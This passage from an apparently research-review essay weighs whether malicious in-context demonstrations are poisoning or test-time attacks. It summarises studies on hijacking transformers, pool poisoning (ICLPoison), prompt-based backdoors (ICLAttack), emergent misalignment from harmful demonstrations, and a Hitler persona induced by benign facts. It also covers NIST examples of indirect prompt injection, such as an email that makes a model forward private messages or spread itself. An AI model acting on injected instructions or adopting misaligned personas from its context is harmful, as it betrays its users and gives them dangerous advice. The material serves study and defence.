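These figures cover only queries that the model could answer with ten good demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word x means", with a real word in place of x, it gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a simpler way to extract function vectors, which needs no prompts with shuffled answers and runs the model only once per prompt.

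All this fits task selection well. The vector seems to trigger an ability the model already has. When Hendel and colleagues translated task vectors into words, they found ones like "English" for translation into English and "capital" for naming capitals, neither of which appeared in the prompts. But Hendel's and Todd's teams mostly chose tasks that a language model would know from pretraining, so their experiments can't show whether a model uses the same mechanism for a task it has never seen.

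A task vector doesn't rule out learning either. Hendel and colleagues call the part of the model that produces it a "learning algorithm" because it turns examples into the parameters of a rule that the remaining layers apply. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. One gradient step from a weight of zero also produces a weighted sum over the demonstrations. If the conjecture is right, a false demonstration would shift the vector according to its weight in the sum, whether one calls the process selection or learning.

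### Where the prior comes from

How much a false demonstration affects a model depends on the model's prior, which depends on training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in small transformers trained on three kinds of problem: regression, classification and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They compared each network with two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one whose prior covers only the tasks in the training data and a generalising one whose prior covers the whole range from which those tasks came.

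With two colours, suppose that training included just two urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. The generalising predictor treats every mix as equally likely beforehand. Their probabilities that the next ball is red are:

| Balls in the prompt | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Four red | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Three red, one blue | 89.0% | 66.7% |

Replacing one ball lowers the memorising predictor's estimate by 1 point and the generalising predictor's by almost 17 points. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, so someone who knows only that a model is Bayesian can infer little about how well it resists false demonstrations.

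Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. This agrees with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a layer learned gradient descent only when its training tasks were varied. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks generalised at first and memorised later. The researchers explain this as a trade-off, in which the log odds of memorising over generalising are

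$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty outweighs the benefit of better predictions early in training, but the benefit is larger later on unless there are so many tasks that memorising is too complex or hardly improves prediction.

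They fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behaviour. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under training conditions not used for fitting (in regression, the average $R^2$ was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). This is much stronger evidence than a Bayesian description made up after the fact. However, it comes from small networks trained on these problems and covers only prompts built from the training tasks.

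Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a similar approach to pretrained models. They drew random curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They then gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from each curve as text, and compared the models' predictions for a new point with those of a Bayesian method that was given the distribution the curve came from.

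As the number of demonstrations grew, the models' errors generally approached those of the Bayesian method, and they were far below the expected error of copying the answer from the nearest point. The curves were random, so the models can't have memorised them during pretraining. At most, they recognised the general task of fitting a curve. For some curves, the models had lower errors than the Bayesian method after a few demonstrations. No method can beat a truly optimal one on average, so the comparison is approximate.

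Akata and colleagues then tried to measure the models' prior. For curves with one input, the predictions fitted rough functions better than smooth ones, but the measure is biased towards rough functions. The researchers found this bias when they applied the measure to predictors known to favour smooth functions. They showed more clearly that they could shift the prior. After they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on smooth curves, the 8-billion-weight model's predictions fitted smooth functions better and its errors on new smooth curves fell. A developer can therefore change how a model responds to demonstrations by training it, though the researchers did not try to make the model resist false demonstrations.

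### Whether the two accounts conflict

In simple cases, Bayesian inference and gradient descent give the same answer. Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, and suppose that the prior for the weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the answers contain noise of variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of the weight is

$$\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2+1}=\frac{10}{6}=\frac53.$$

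The slope of the loss at a weight of 0 is −5, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1/3 also gives 5/3. If an attacker changes the 4 to −4, both methods give −1. The gradient version still includes the prior, because the starting weight of 0 is the prior's mean and the learning rate reflects how narrow the prior is compared with the noise.

The Bayesian estimate here is ridge regression, which Akyürek and colleagues found was the closest match to their two- to four-layer transformers. It is also the generalising predictor for regression in Wurgaft and colleagues' work. In *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), Yao, Jia and colleagues prove a more general version of the connection. They show that with a squared loss, fixed features and a linear final step, adjusting a model's parameters to the context and using the context to steer a fixed model both amount to a form of ridge regression.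 The two accounts can therefore agree, but the proof does not establish that they do in GPT-3, because language models do not meet these conditions exactly.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses David Marr's distinction, standard in cognitive science, between the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps the system takes. Behaviour that looks Bayesian does not show that a system applies Bayes' rule internally. The theorem by Xie and colleagues is about the computational level, while gradient descent and Newton's method are algorithms, so a network could approximate the Bayesian answer by taking gradient steps.

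The accounts conflict in their stronger forms. If a model can only choose from a fixed list of tasks, it can't fit an arbitrary new rule. The results with abstract labels and random curves count against this view, unless the list includes very general tasks. Random labels should ruin the performance of a model that learns only from the pairs in its prompt, but in many classification tasks they don't. The results fit a model whose prior is strong for some tasks and weak for others, and either account can accommodate that.

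There is also evidence that language models are not exactly Bayesian. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average when it adds its own guesses to the data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that language models violate this rule, called the martingale property. Their sensitivity to the order of demonstrations, described earlier, is further evidence. These findings rule out exact Bayesian inference on independent examples, but they are less of a problem for Xie and colleagues' theory, because it says the model treats the prompt as a continuous text, in which order matters.

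## The case for calling malicious examples poisoning

A malicious demonstration can change a model's answers to queries that the attacker did not write. In an evasion attack, by contrast, a spammer who disguises a message may get it through, but the filter treats all other mail as before. Researchers who call malicious demonstrations poisoning mostly do so because of this difference. In their view, demonstrations serve as a training set because they determine the rule that the model applies to later queries, so corrupting them corrupts the rule.

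### Demonstrations in the role of a training set

The clearest statement of this argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In ordinary reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies the rewards during training. Falsifying them after training would usually have no effect, because the agent no longer uses rewards. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, point out that falsified rewards can still affect a trained agent that learns in context. The agent's prompt contains its earlier actions and their rewards, which it uses to choose its next action while its weights stay fixed.

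Suppose such an agent must find out which of two adverts gets more clicks. If an attacker swaps the click counts, the agent will settle on the worse advert and keep showing it. Sasnauskas and colleagues say that such attacks "attack the learning algorithm implemented in-context". They call them "test-time reward poisoning", using "poisoning" to describe what the attacker corrupts and "test-time" to describe when. They stress that the corruption does not affect the agent's training.

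The regression example shows the same effect in numbers. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.4, one gradient step from 0 gives a weight of 2. Suppose an attacker changes the first label from 2 to −18. The slope of the loss at 0 is then half of $(0+18)\times1+(0-4)\times2$, or 5, so the step moves the weight to −2. Every query except 0 now gets an answer with the wrong sign:

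| Query | Answer with the original demonstrations | Answer with the corrupted label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 |
| −5 | −10 | 10 |

An attacker who could alter only queries could also get −6 by changing a 3 to −3, but this would affect no other query. The attention layer that imitates the gradient step gives the same wrong answers.

More generally, changing the label of demonstration $i$ by an amount $c$ changes the prediction for a query $x$ by

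$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,c\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The attacker chooses $c$ without needing to know $x$, and the change affects every query whose input overlaps with that of the corrupted demonstration.

An attacker who controls one label can set the whole rule if each demonstration has a single input feature, but can move the weights in only one direction if it has several. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 2, and the learning rate is 2. One gradient step gives the weights (2, 2). If the attacker changes the first label to −6, the weights become (−6, 2). The answer to the query (1, 1) changes from 4 to −4, and the answer to (1, 4) falls from 10 to 2, but the answer to (0, 1) is still 2. To control the whole rule, the attacker would have to corrupt more demonstrations or change inputs as well as labels.

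### One corrupted example in a linear transformer

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker who knows the query can control the model's answer exactly, however many inputs there are. Their proof covers a single layer of linear attention trained on regression prompts. In this attack, which they call hijacking, the attacker alters demonstrations so that the model gives a chosen output. They place their work within research on "data contamination/poisoning", which studies how to learn from data that an attacker has partly corrupted, and distinguish it from research on small changes to a model's input.

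Their proof uses the finding by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that training leads such a layer to take one preconditioned gradient step. If the attacker replaces one of $M$ demonstrations with an input $a$ and a label $b$, the layer's prediction for the query $x$ is

$$\frac{b\,(a^\top Wx)+R}{M},$$

where the matrix $W$ contains the learning rates and $R$ is the sum of $y_i\,(x_i^\top Wx)$ over the other demonstrations. To get a chosen answer $t$, the attacker sets the prediction equal to it and solves for the label:

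$$b=\frac{Mt-R}{a^\top Wx}.$$

In the example with one input, $M$ is 2, $W$ is 0.4 and the query is 3. For a target of −6, the formula gives $(-12-9.6)/1.2$, or −18, the corrupted label used above.

The theorem shows that an attacker can produce a chosen answer by replacing any single demonstration. If the attacker picks the new input at random from the same distribution as the others, some label will produce that answer. If the attacker instead picks any label other than 0, some input will produce it. The result holds with probability 1, because the formula fails only in cases such as a random input exactly at right angles to $Wx$. It also holds at every stage of training, at least when training is idealised as infinitely small steps.

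However, both parts require the attacker to know the query and the other demonstrations. The attacker controls the answer to that one query, and the same change shifts the answers to other queries by amounts the attacker doesn't choose. The poisoning argument needs more than this, since an attacker who corrupts a training set usually can't see later inputs in advance.

The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the corrupted values. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, each prompt had 40 demonstrations with 20 inputs each, which makes the layer's best learning rate 40/61, or about 0.66. To move the answer by 1, an attacker would typically have to change one label by about 14, while most ordinary labels lie between −9 and 9. A shift of 5 would take a label far outside that range. Changing the input is more efficient, because the attacker can point it in the same direction as the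 query.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the learning method. One gradient step works well on clean data, but it cannot recognise and exclude outliers. Ordinary least squares has the same problem.

### Larger transformers

The theorem does not cover softmax attention or deep networks, so Anwar and colleagues tested these experimentally. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, mostly with eight layers, on the same regression problems. Then they used full access to the models' weights to attack them, adjusting the chosen demonstrations step by step to bring the prediction closer to a target. For each prompt, they drew a second rule unrelated to the true one and used its answer to the query as the target. They measured the prediction's distance from the true answer and from the target, averaging each over 1,000 prompts and three training runs.

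Changing the input of a single demonstration was usually enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Changing labels was less effective, and the attacker generally needed to change several, whereas in the theorem one is enough. Part of the reason may be that an input gives the attacker 20 numbers to adjust and a label only one. Least squares showed a similar pattern when the researchers attacked it with a fixed amount of computation.

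Models with longer prompts were harder to hijack when the number of corrupted demonstrations was fixed, but prompt length made almost no difference when the proportion was fixed. A gradient step would behave this way because it divides each demonstration's influence by the total number of demonstrations. One corrupted demonstration among 20 has twice the influence of one among 40, and the same influence as two among 40 that push in the same direction. Researchers often describe attacks on training sets by proportion too, as Nelson and colleagues did for SpamBayes. The effect of prompt length fits the poisoning argument, but any method that averages over its examples would produce the same effect.

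Anwar and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. In one version, they trained the transformer on attacked prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps. In the other, they trained it normally for 500,000 steps and then on attacked prompts for another 100,000. The results were:

- Both versions made the models much harder to hijack, and there was little difference between them.
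- Training against attacks on three demonstrations also gave considerable protection against attacks on seven, especially when the attacker changed inputs.
- Training against one type of attack helped somewhat against the other. Models trained on altered labels became moderately better at resisting altered inputs, and the reverse.
- Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training on altered labels and very little after training on altered inputs.

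They call this success surprising because statisticians have found it hard to design regression methods that resist corrupted data. But they caution that linear regression is a simple task.

If demonstrations count as training data, adversarial training is a way for the defender to choose a better learning procedure $H$. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe their method similarly. They trained an agent alongside attackers that falsified its rewards, so that it would learn a learning algorithm that resists corruption. Against learned attackers, the agent did better than standard algorithms for the same problems, including some designed for corrupted rewards.

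Adding layers did not consistently make the transformers more robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper transformers are more robust to a milder attack in which every demonstration is correctly labeled. The attacker picks inputs that closely resemble the query but lie just across the boundary between two categories, so their true label is the opposite of the query's. They model a network with $L$ layers as taking $L$ gradient steps with the best possible learning rates, and prove that more layers allow finer steps, which these examples disturb less.

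GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The models correctly named tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but answered "basketball" after the prompt repeatedly stated that Nadal is not good at playing basketball. The 12-layer model needed two repetitions, the 24-layer model eight and the 36-layer model eleven. This is only weak support for the theory, since GPT-2 may just have repeated a word that appeared several times in the prompt.

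The two sets of results may not conflict, because Anwar's attackers could use any values, while Li's were limited to correct examples. Li's milder attack also shows that an attacker can corrupt a set of demonstrations without including a false one. The same is true of training data. Barreno and colleagues' imaginary spammer sent a harmless message, which the filter correctly learned as legitimate mail.

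### Attacks that miss their target

If the larger transformers took a gradient step on their demonstrations, an attack calculated for a gradient step should work on them. Anwar and colleagues tested this by attacking GPT-2-style transformers of several depths with the formulas from their theorem. The predictions became much worse but did not land near the attacker's target. On trained single-layer linear transformers, attacks using the same formulas moved predictions almost exactly to the target.

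This matters because it is tempting to infer a shared algorithm from a shared weakness. One bad example can badly mislead gradient descent, and one bad example can badly mislead a transformer, so the transformer might seem to be running gradient descent. But many different methods have this weakness. The demonstrations (1, −18) and (2, 4), which the attacker designed to get −6 from a gradient step at a learning rate of 0.4, have the following effects on three methods:

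| Method | Weight from clean demonstrations | Weight from corrupted demonstrations | Answer to a query of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.4 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Average of label divided by input | 2 | −8 | −24 |

All three methods give an answer with the wrong sign, so the error alone is weak evidence of which one is running. An exact hit is much stronger evidence because it depends on the details of the calculation. The larger transformers made the errors but not the exact hits, so their vulnerability supports the claim that demonstrations act like training data, but not the claim that the models process them by gradient descent.

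An attack that misses its target does not rule out gradient descent either. The second method in the table also takes a gradient step, and the attack misses only because it was computed for the wrong learning rate. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found could come from different settings of the same algorithm. Their formulas also assume a single gradient step, and earlier work had shown that deep networks outperform a single step on clean prompts.

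The comparison with least squares is more informative, since Akyürek and colleagues had found that deep transformers closely match it on ordinary prompts. On attacked prompts, the match got worse as the attacker's target moved further from the true answer. The gap was especially large when the researchers designed the attack for the transformer, which suggests that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random training seed, although they transferred well between networks with three or six layers. Networks that do equally well on clean data may therefore process corrupted data differently.

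### Poisoning a pool of examples

Language models offer a more realistic test, because an attacker may be able to tamper with stored examples without seeing the prompts that later include them. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this case with an attack called ICLPoison. The attacker can change some or all of the examples in a pool from which the user later draws demonstrations at random. The attacker does not know the queries, the model, the prompt's layout or the number of demonstrations.

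Standard poisoning methods exploit the loss that a model minimises in training. In-context learning has no explicit loss, so He and colleagues instead built on Hendel and colleagues' work on task vectors. Using an openly available model, they searched for small changes to the wording of each example that would strongly disturb the internal numbers representing the task. They left the labels correct and changed at most five words, characters or tokens per example.

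With five demonstrations from a completely poisoned pool, the accuracies were:

| Model and task | Clean examples | Random labels | Some words replaced with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews (SST2) | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, emotions in tweets | 73.1% | 43.6% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, news topics | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4, film reviews (SST2) | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
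| GPT-4, news topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% |

The attack had a smaller effect on GPT-4, perhaps partly because the researchers had no access to its internals and designed the changes on Llama 2 7B. In the random-label column, accuracy fell only slightly for film reviews, which agrees with the results of Min and colleagues. It fell by about 30 and 16 points on the other two Llama tasks, contrary to the statement by He and colleagues that random labels lower accuracy by less than 7 points.

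Llama's score of 18.5% is much lower than guessing between the two labels would give, so the model must often have answered with the opposite label or a word that was not a label. The second seems more likely, because the demonstrations contained only correct labels, which gave the model no reason to reverse them. If so, the attack stopped the model from doing the task without teaching it a false rule, which would still count as an availability attack.

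Poisoning a whole pool would be hard for an attacker, so the researchers also poisoned only part of it. On SST2, Llama's accuracy fell by more than 7 points when they altered 10% of the examples, and by 15 points when they altered 20%. With five random demonstrations, about 41% of prompts will contain at least one altered example at the 10% rate, and 67% at the 20% rate. If prompts without altered examples are unaffected, accuracy on prompts with them must have fallen by roughly 17 and 22 points.

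This is probably the best evidence from language models for the poisoning argument. The attacker only tampers with a store of data, and the model then makes mistakes on queries the attacker has never seen.

### Backdoors in the prompt

Attackers sometimes poison training data to plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, which makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that demonstrations can create a similar effect without any fine-tuning, using a method they call ICLAttack.

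In one version of the attack, some of the demonstrations with the attacker's preferred label also contain the trigger, an innocuous sentence. All the labels are correct, so checking them reveals no mistake. A model given these demonstrations tends to associate the trigger with that label and to output it whenever a query contains the trigger.

The researchers tested models with 1.3 to 180 billion weights on sentiment, offensive language and news topics. They counted an attack as successful when a query containing the trigger got the attacker's label instead of the correct one. For Meta's OPT models, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on average across the three tasks. With the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model on SST-2, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, while accuracy on clean queries barely changed, from 91.2% to 91.3%. Judging by the models' outputs alone, this looks very much like a backdoor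 planted by training.

The first version still requires the trigger to be in the query, so the attacker has to influence both the demonstrations (the training move $A_T$) and the query (the evaluation move $A_E$). The second version uses the wording of the prompt template as the trigger. Because the template surrounds every query, the attacker doesn't need to influence the query, and users get the attacker's answer whatever they write. However, the model then behaves badly on all queries for as long as the template is in place, whereas a backdoor is usually defined by selective behaviour.

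Zhao and colleagues also give the attacker much more power than He and colleagues do. They assume the attacker can control how the service builds its prompts, while users can only submit queries. Someone with that control could tell the model which answer to give. The high success rates therefore show that models can pick up a hidden association from a few examples, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

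### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmful demonstrations can have the same effect without changing the weights. This parallel supports calling such demonstrations poisoning, because the damage extends to questions unrelated to them.

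Afonin and colleagues attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it grew when they instructed models to give the context priority. Liu and colleagues tested whether reading harmful text was enough or whether the model had to treat it as behaviour to imitate. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, each set on either finance or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as demonstrations of an assistant answering questions or as excerpts from documents. The researchers then asked 64 other questions and had a second model judge the answers, with people checking a sample.

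The demonstrations produced more misaligned answers than the documents did, by 30 percentage points for finance and about 32 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine, illegal acts or people in acute distress. On these, the financial demonstrations led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. In one case, a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad, and the model suggested cutting off sources of support.

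The effect varied greatly between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect for finance, about 11 points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, and most of the smaller open models refused to follow the examples or became incoherent. In Gemini, the financial advice had its largest effect with two to eight examples. The effect was smaller in longer prompts because the model refused them more often.

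When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the harmful financial documents, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 68%. In a separate test, the same kind of instruction had no such effect with safe documents, so the content of the documents mattered. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also explain this pattern. A model that imitates a reckless assistant may be doing what the prompt seems to ask for, without having learned anything in a meaningful sense.

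The fine-tuned version of the effect also depends on how the data is presented. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote fine-tuning data in a different format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced the resulting misalignment by about half on average.

The same paper also gives a reason for caution. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The researchers did not find this pattern when they used prompts to make a model adopt an evil persona, and they conclude that the two effects are fundamentally different. If harmful demonstrations work like these prompts, they resemble poisoned training data only in their results.

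Demonstrations can have a broad effect without being harmful. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace or favourite music, presented as the model's own answers to questions. After about six such facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to answer other questions as Hitler. With more facts, its average alignment score on 38 varied questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The researchers could also tie the persona to a formatting tag so that it appeared mostly when a question included the tag, in effect creating a backdoor using only the prompt.

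Fine-tuning on other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, had caused similar shifts, but putting up to 90 of these facts in a prompt had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a coherent persona the model already knows from pretraining, which fits the view that prompts select something the model already knows. In a reply to a reader, one of them agreed that the prompted persona is "largely role-play" and said that early experiments suggest fine-tuned personas go deeper.

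### Finding out what was in the prompt

Demonstrations also resemble training data in how they leak private information. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular record was in its training set. These attacks work because models often respond differently to examples they trained on. Learning that a record was included can be harmful. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, for example, it reveals the person's diagnosis.

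Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a text was among the demonstrations in a prompt. The attacker can query a service whose prompt contains a fixed, hidden set of demonstrations, but sees only the text of the replies. The most successful attacks relied on two signs that a text was in the prompt: the model was more likely to complete it in its original wording, and it kept giving the correct label for longer when the attacker repeatedly suggested a wrong one.

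With one demonstration in the prompt, the second sign identified it almost perfectly in most tests on LLaMA and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion weights each. On GPT-3.5, the best attack was right more than 80% of the time on a question-classification dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacks became less accurate as the number of demonstrations grew. With six, demonstrations in the middle of the prompt were sometimes harder to detect than those at the beginning or end. In one test on GPT-3.5, the attacker was right about 64% of the time for the first demonstration and 61% for the third.

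The parallel with training is close but not complete. A model that leaks its training data must have stored some trace of that data in its weights. A prompted model can copy the demonstrations directly from its context, so leaking them doesn't show that it has learned from them. Wen and colleagues call the prompt the model's training data in their introduction, but they later warn that the term "might be misleading" because no retraining takes place.

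Their attacks also depend on the service using the same demonstrations for everyone, much as a trained model has one training set for all its users. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) notes that existing attacks become less practical when a service picks demonstrations at random, because the record the attacker seeks will rarely be in the prompt.

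## The case for calling malicious examples test-time attacks

Wen and colleagues were cautious because nothing retrains the model, and the opposing view builds on this point. On this strict view, an attack is poisoning only if it changes what a model stores during training. A malicious demonstration is part of the input, however much it looks like a training example, so using one is a test-time attack, meaning an attack on a finished model in use.

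### Weights, duration and access

A frozen model's weights are identical before and after it reads a malicious demonstration, and anyone with a copy of them can check this. Implicit updates don't weaken this argument. In the identity that Dherin and colleagues proved, the query is a single token and all the text before it is context, so if the query is an email, most of the email is context too. If text counted as training data whenever some change of weights would have the same effect, a misspelled word in a spammer's own message would be training data, and ordinary evasion would be poisoning. The strict view avoids this by counting only weight changes that actually happen.

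A malicious demonstration also stops having an effect once it leaves the context. In the earlier regression example, changing one label from 4 to −4 changed the output of both the trained model and the attention layer from 6 to −3.6. If someone corrects the label, the layer outputs 6 the next time it runs, but the trained model keeps outputting −3.6 until someone retrains it.

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a large model. According to NIST, researchers have found backdoors in pretrained models that survive fine-tuning or additional safety training. The backdoored weights also serve every user, whereas a corrupted prompt affects only the conversations that contain it.

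Finally, an attacker who puts malicious examples in a prompt needs no access to training. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it describes all involve systems that kept training after their release, unlike a model with frozen weights. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, after users had poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

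This last argument is weaker for language models, because their developers collect training text from all over the web. NIST itself warns that attackers may be able to buy some of the domains a published dataset links to and replace their content. A malicious page could enter one model's training data and another model's prompt, and the attacker would have done the same thing in both cases.

### NIST's division by stage

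NIST's 2025 taxonomy comes close to making the strict view official, although it is voluntary guidance. It defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage, and the training stage as the one in which the model learns its parameters. For generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker may have:

- Training data control means inserting or changing training examples. Attackers use it for data poisoning.
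- Model control means changing the model's parameters, for example to plant a backdoor or remove safety training.
- Query access means sending inputs to the model. Attackers use it for direct prompting attacks, such as jailbreaks, which try to get around restrictions on what the model may produce.
- Resource control means changing documents, web pages or other material that the model reads at run time. It leads to indirect prompt injection.

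The last of these is called "indirect" because the attacker is a third party rather than the model's user, who is often the victim.

An attacker who types malicious demonstrations into a prompt is using the capability of query access, and one who plants them in a collection from which a service later fetches examples is using resource control. Neither counts as poisoning under NIST's definition.

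NIST's wording is less strict than its definition. It lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker tampers with the documents that a retrieval system searches for relevant material to add to the prompt. NIST cites an attack called Phantom, which needs only one malicious document to make the model serve several different aims of the attacker. The glossary also loosely describes retrieval as a way to modify a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining, though the new knowledge is in the documents and not in the model. Still, NIST classifies these attacks by when the model reads the material, even where it uses the word "poisoning".

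### Prompt injection as a third category

Prompt injection does not alter training, so it would be an exploratory attack in the 2006 scheme. But it differs enough from classic evasion to need its own name. Evasion affects only the model's answer to the disguised input, whereas in indirect prompt injection, text written by an attacker can affect how the model handles somebody else's request.

The attacker can also replace the model's task instead of just causing a wrong answer. NIST describes a malicious email that makes a model in an email program forward private messages to the attacker. Another email could spread like a computer worm by telling the model to send similar emails to all the user's contacts. Injected text can also forbid the model to use its search tool or give it a time-consuming task before it answers.

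These attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the demonstrations, any retrieved documents and the query as one sequence of tokens, and it has to infer which parts to follow.

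A spammer who writes "w4tches" hopes the filter will fail to recognise an advert for watches, while one who adds "Label this message as legitimate" wants the model given the spam prompt to follow the message instead of classifying it. SpamBayes could not have followed that instruction, because it only counted words.

| | Poisoning | Classic evasion | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Training data or the model itself | The input that the model will misjudge | Other material that the model reads while doing a task |
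| Whether the weights change | Yes | No | No |
| Typical mechanism | The model learns a bad rule | The input exploits errors in a fixed rule | The model treats data as instructions |

Mislabelled demonstrations don't fit neatly into the last column. A budget memo labelled "spam" contains no instruction. NIST's broad definition of prompt injection would still cover it, because it includes any attack that exploits the way a system joins untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. But the comparison with SQL injection no longer helps. The service relies on the model picking up a pattern from the demonstrations, and the model does so. Separating instructions from data would not stop the attack, because the false label is already part of the data. In this respect, a bad demonstration is more like a bad training example than an injected command.

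### Training data and input data in European law

The EU's AI Act also separates data used in training from data used at run time. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines training data as data for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Input data is what a system receives, or acquires itself, and uses to produce an output. Demonstrations are input data under these definitions, because the model uses them to produce an answer and nobody fits its parameters to them. Documents that a system retrieves are also input data, because the system acquires them itself.

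An implicit update is unlikely to change this. The Act refers to the parameters of the AI system, and the natural reading is that these are the numbers that training sets and stores. One could argue that the small regression model inside a transformer has its own parameters, which the demonstrations determine, but the natural reading would exclude them.

*Article 15*, also in the Commission's edition, requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attack. Its list of AI-specific threats includes:

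- attempts to manipulate the training data set, which it calls data poisoning
- attempts to manipulate pretrained components used in training, or model poisoning
- inputs designed to make the model err, for which it gives the names "adversarial examples or model evasion"
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, makes the same distinction. It links data poisoning to training data sets and adversarial attacks to trained models, in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which interprets the rules in machine-learning terms, also contrasts training data with "input (test) data".

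Article 15 does not list prompt injection. A malicious demonstration fits the article's description of an input designed to make the model err, though the names in brackets suit it less well. An injected command to forward someone's email is harder to classify, because the model may carry it out without making an error in the usual sense. However, the article also requires resilience against any attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This requirement is broad enough to cover both attacks, whether or not they are called poisoning.

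The label could matter more for the rules on data quality. The Act requires the training, validation and testing data sets of a high-risk system to meet quality criteria. If demonstrations were training data, a hiring tool that showed a language model past decisions as demonstrations would need those decisions to meet the criteria too.

Article 15 is less clear about systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market", which must have safeguards against the risk of biased outputs influencing their later inputs. A model with frozen weights that saves notes on its work and reads them later has this kind of feedback loop, but whether it "continues to learn" is debatable because Article 3 does not define learning.

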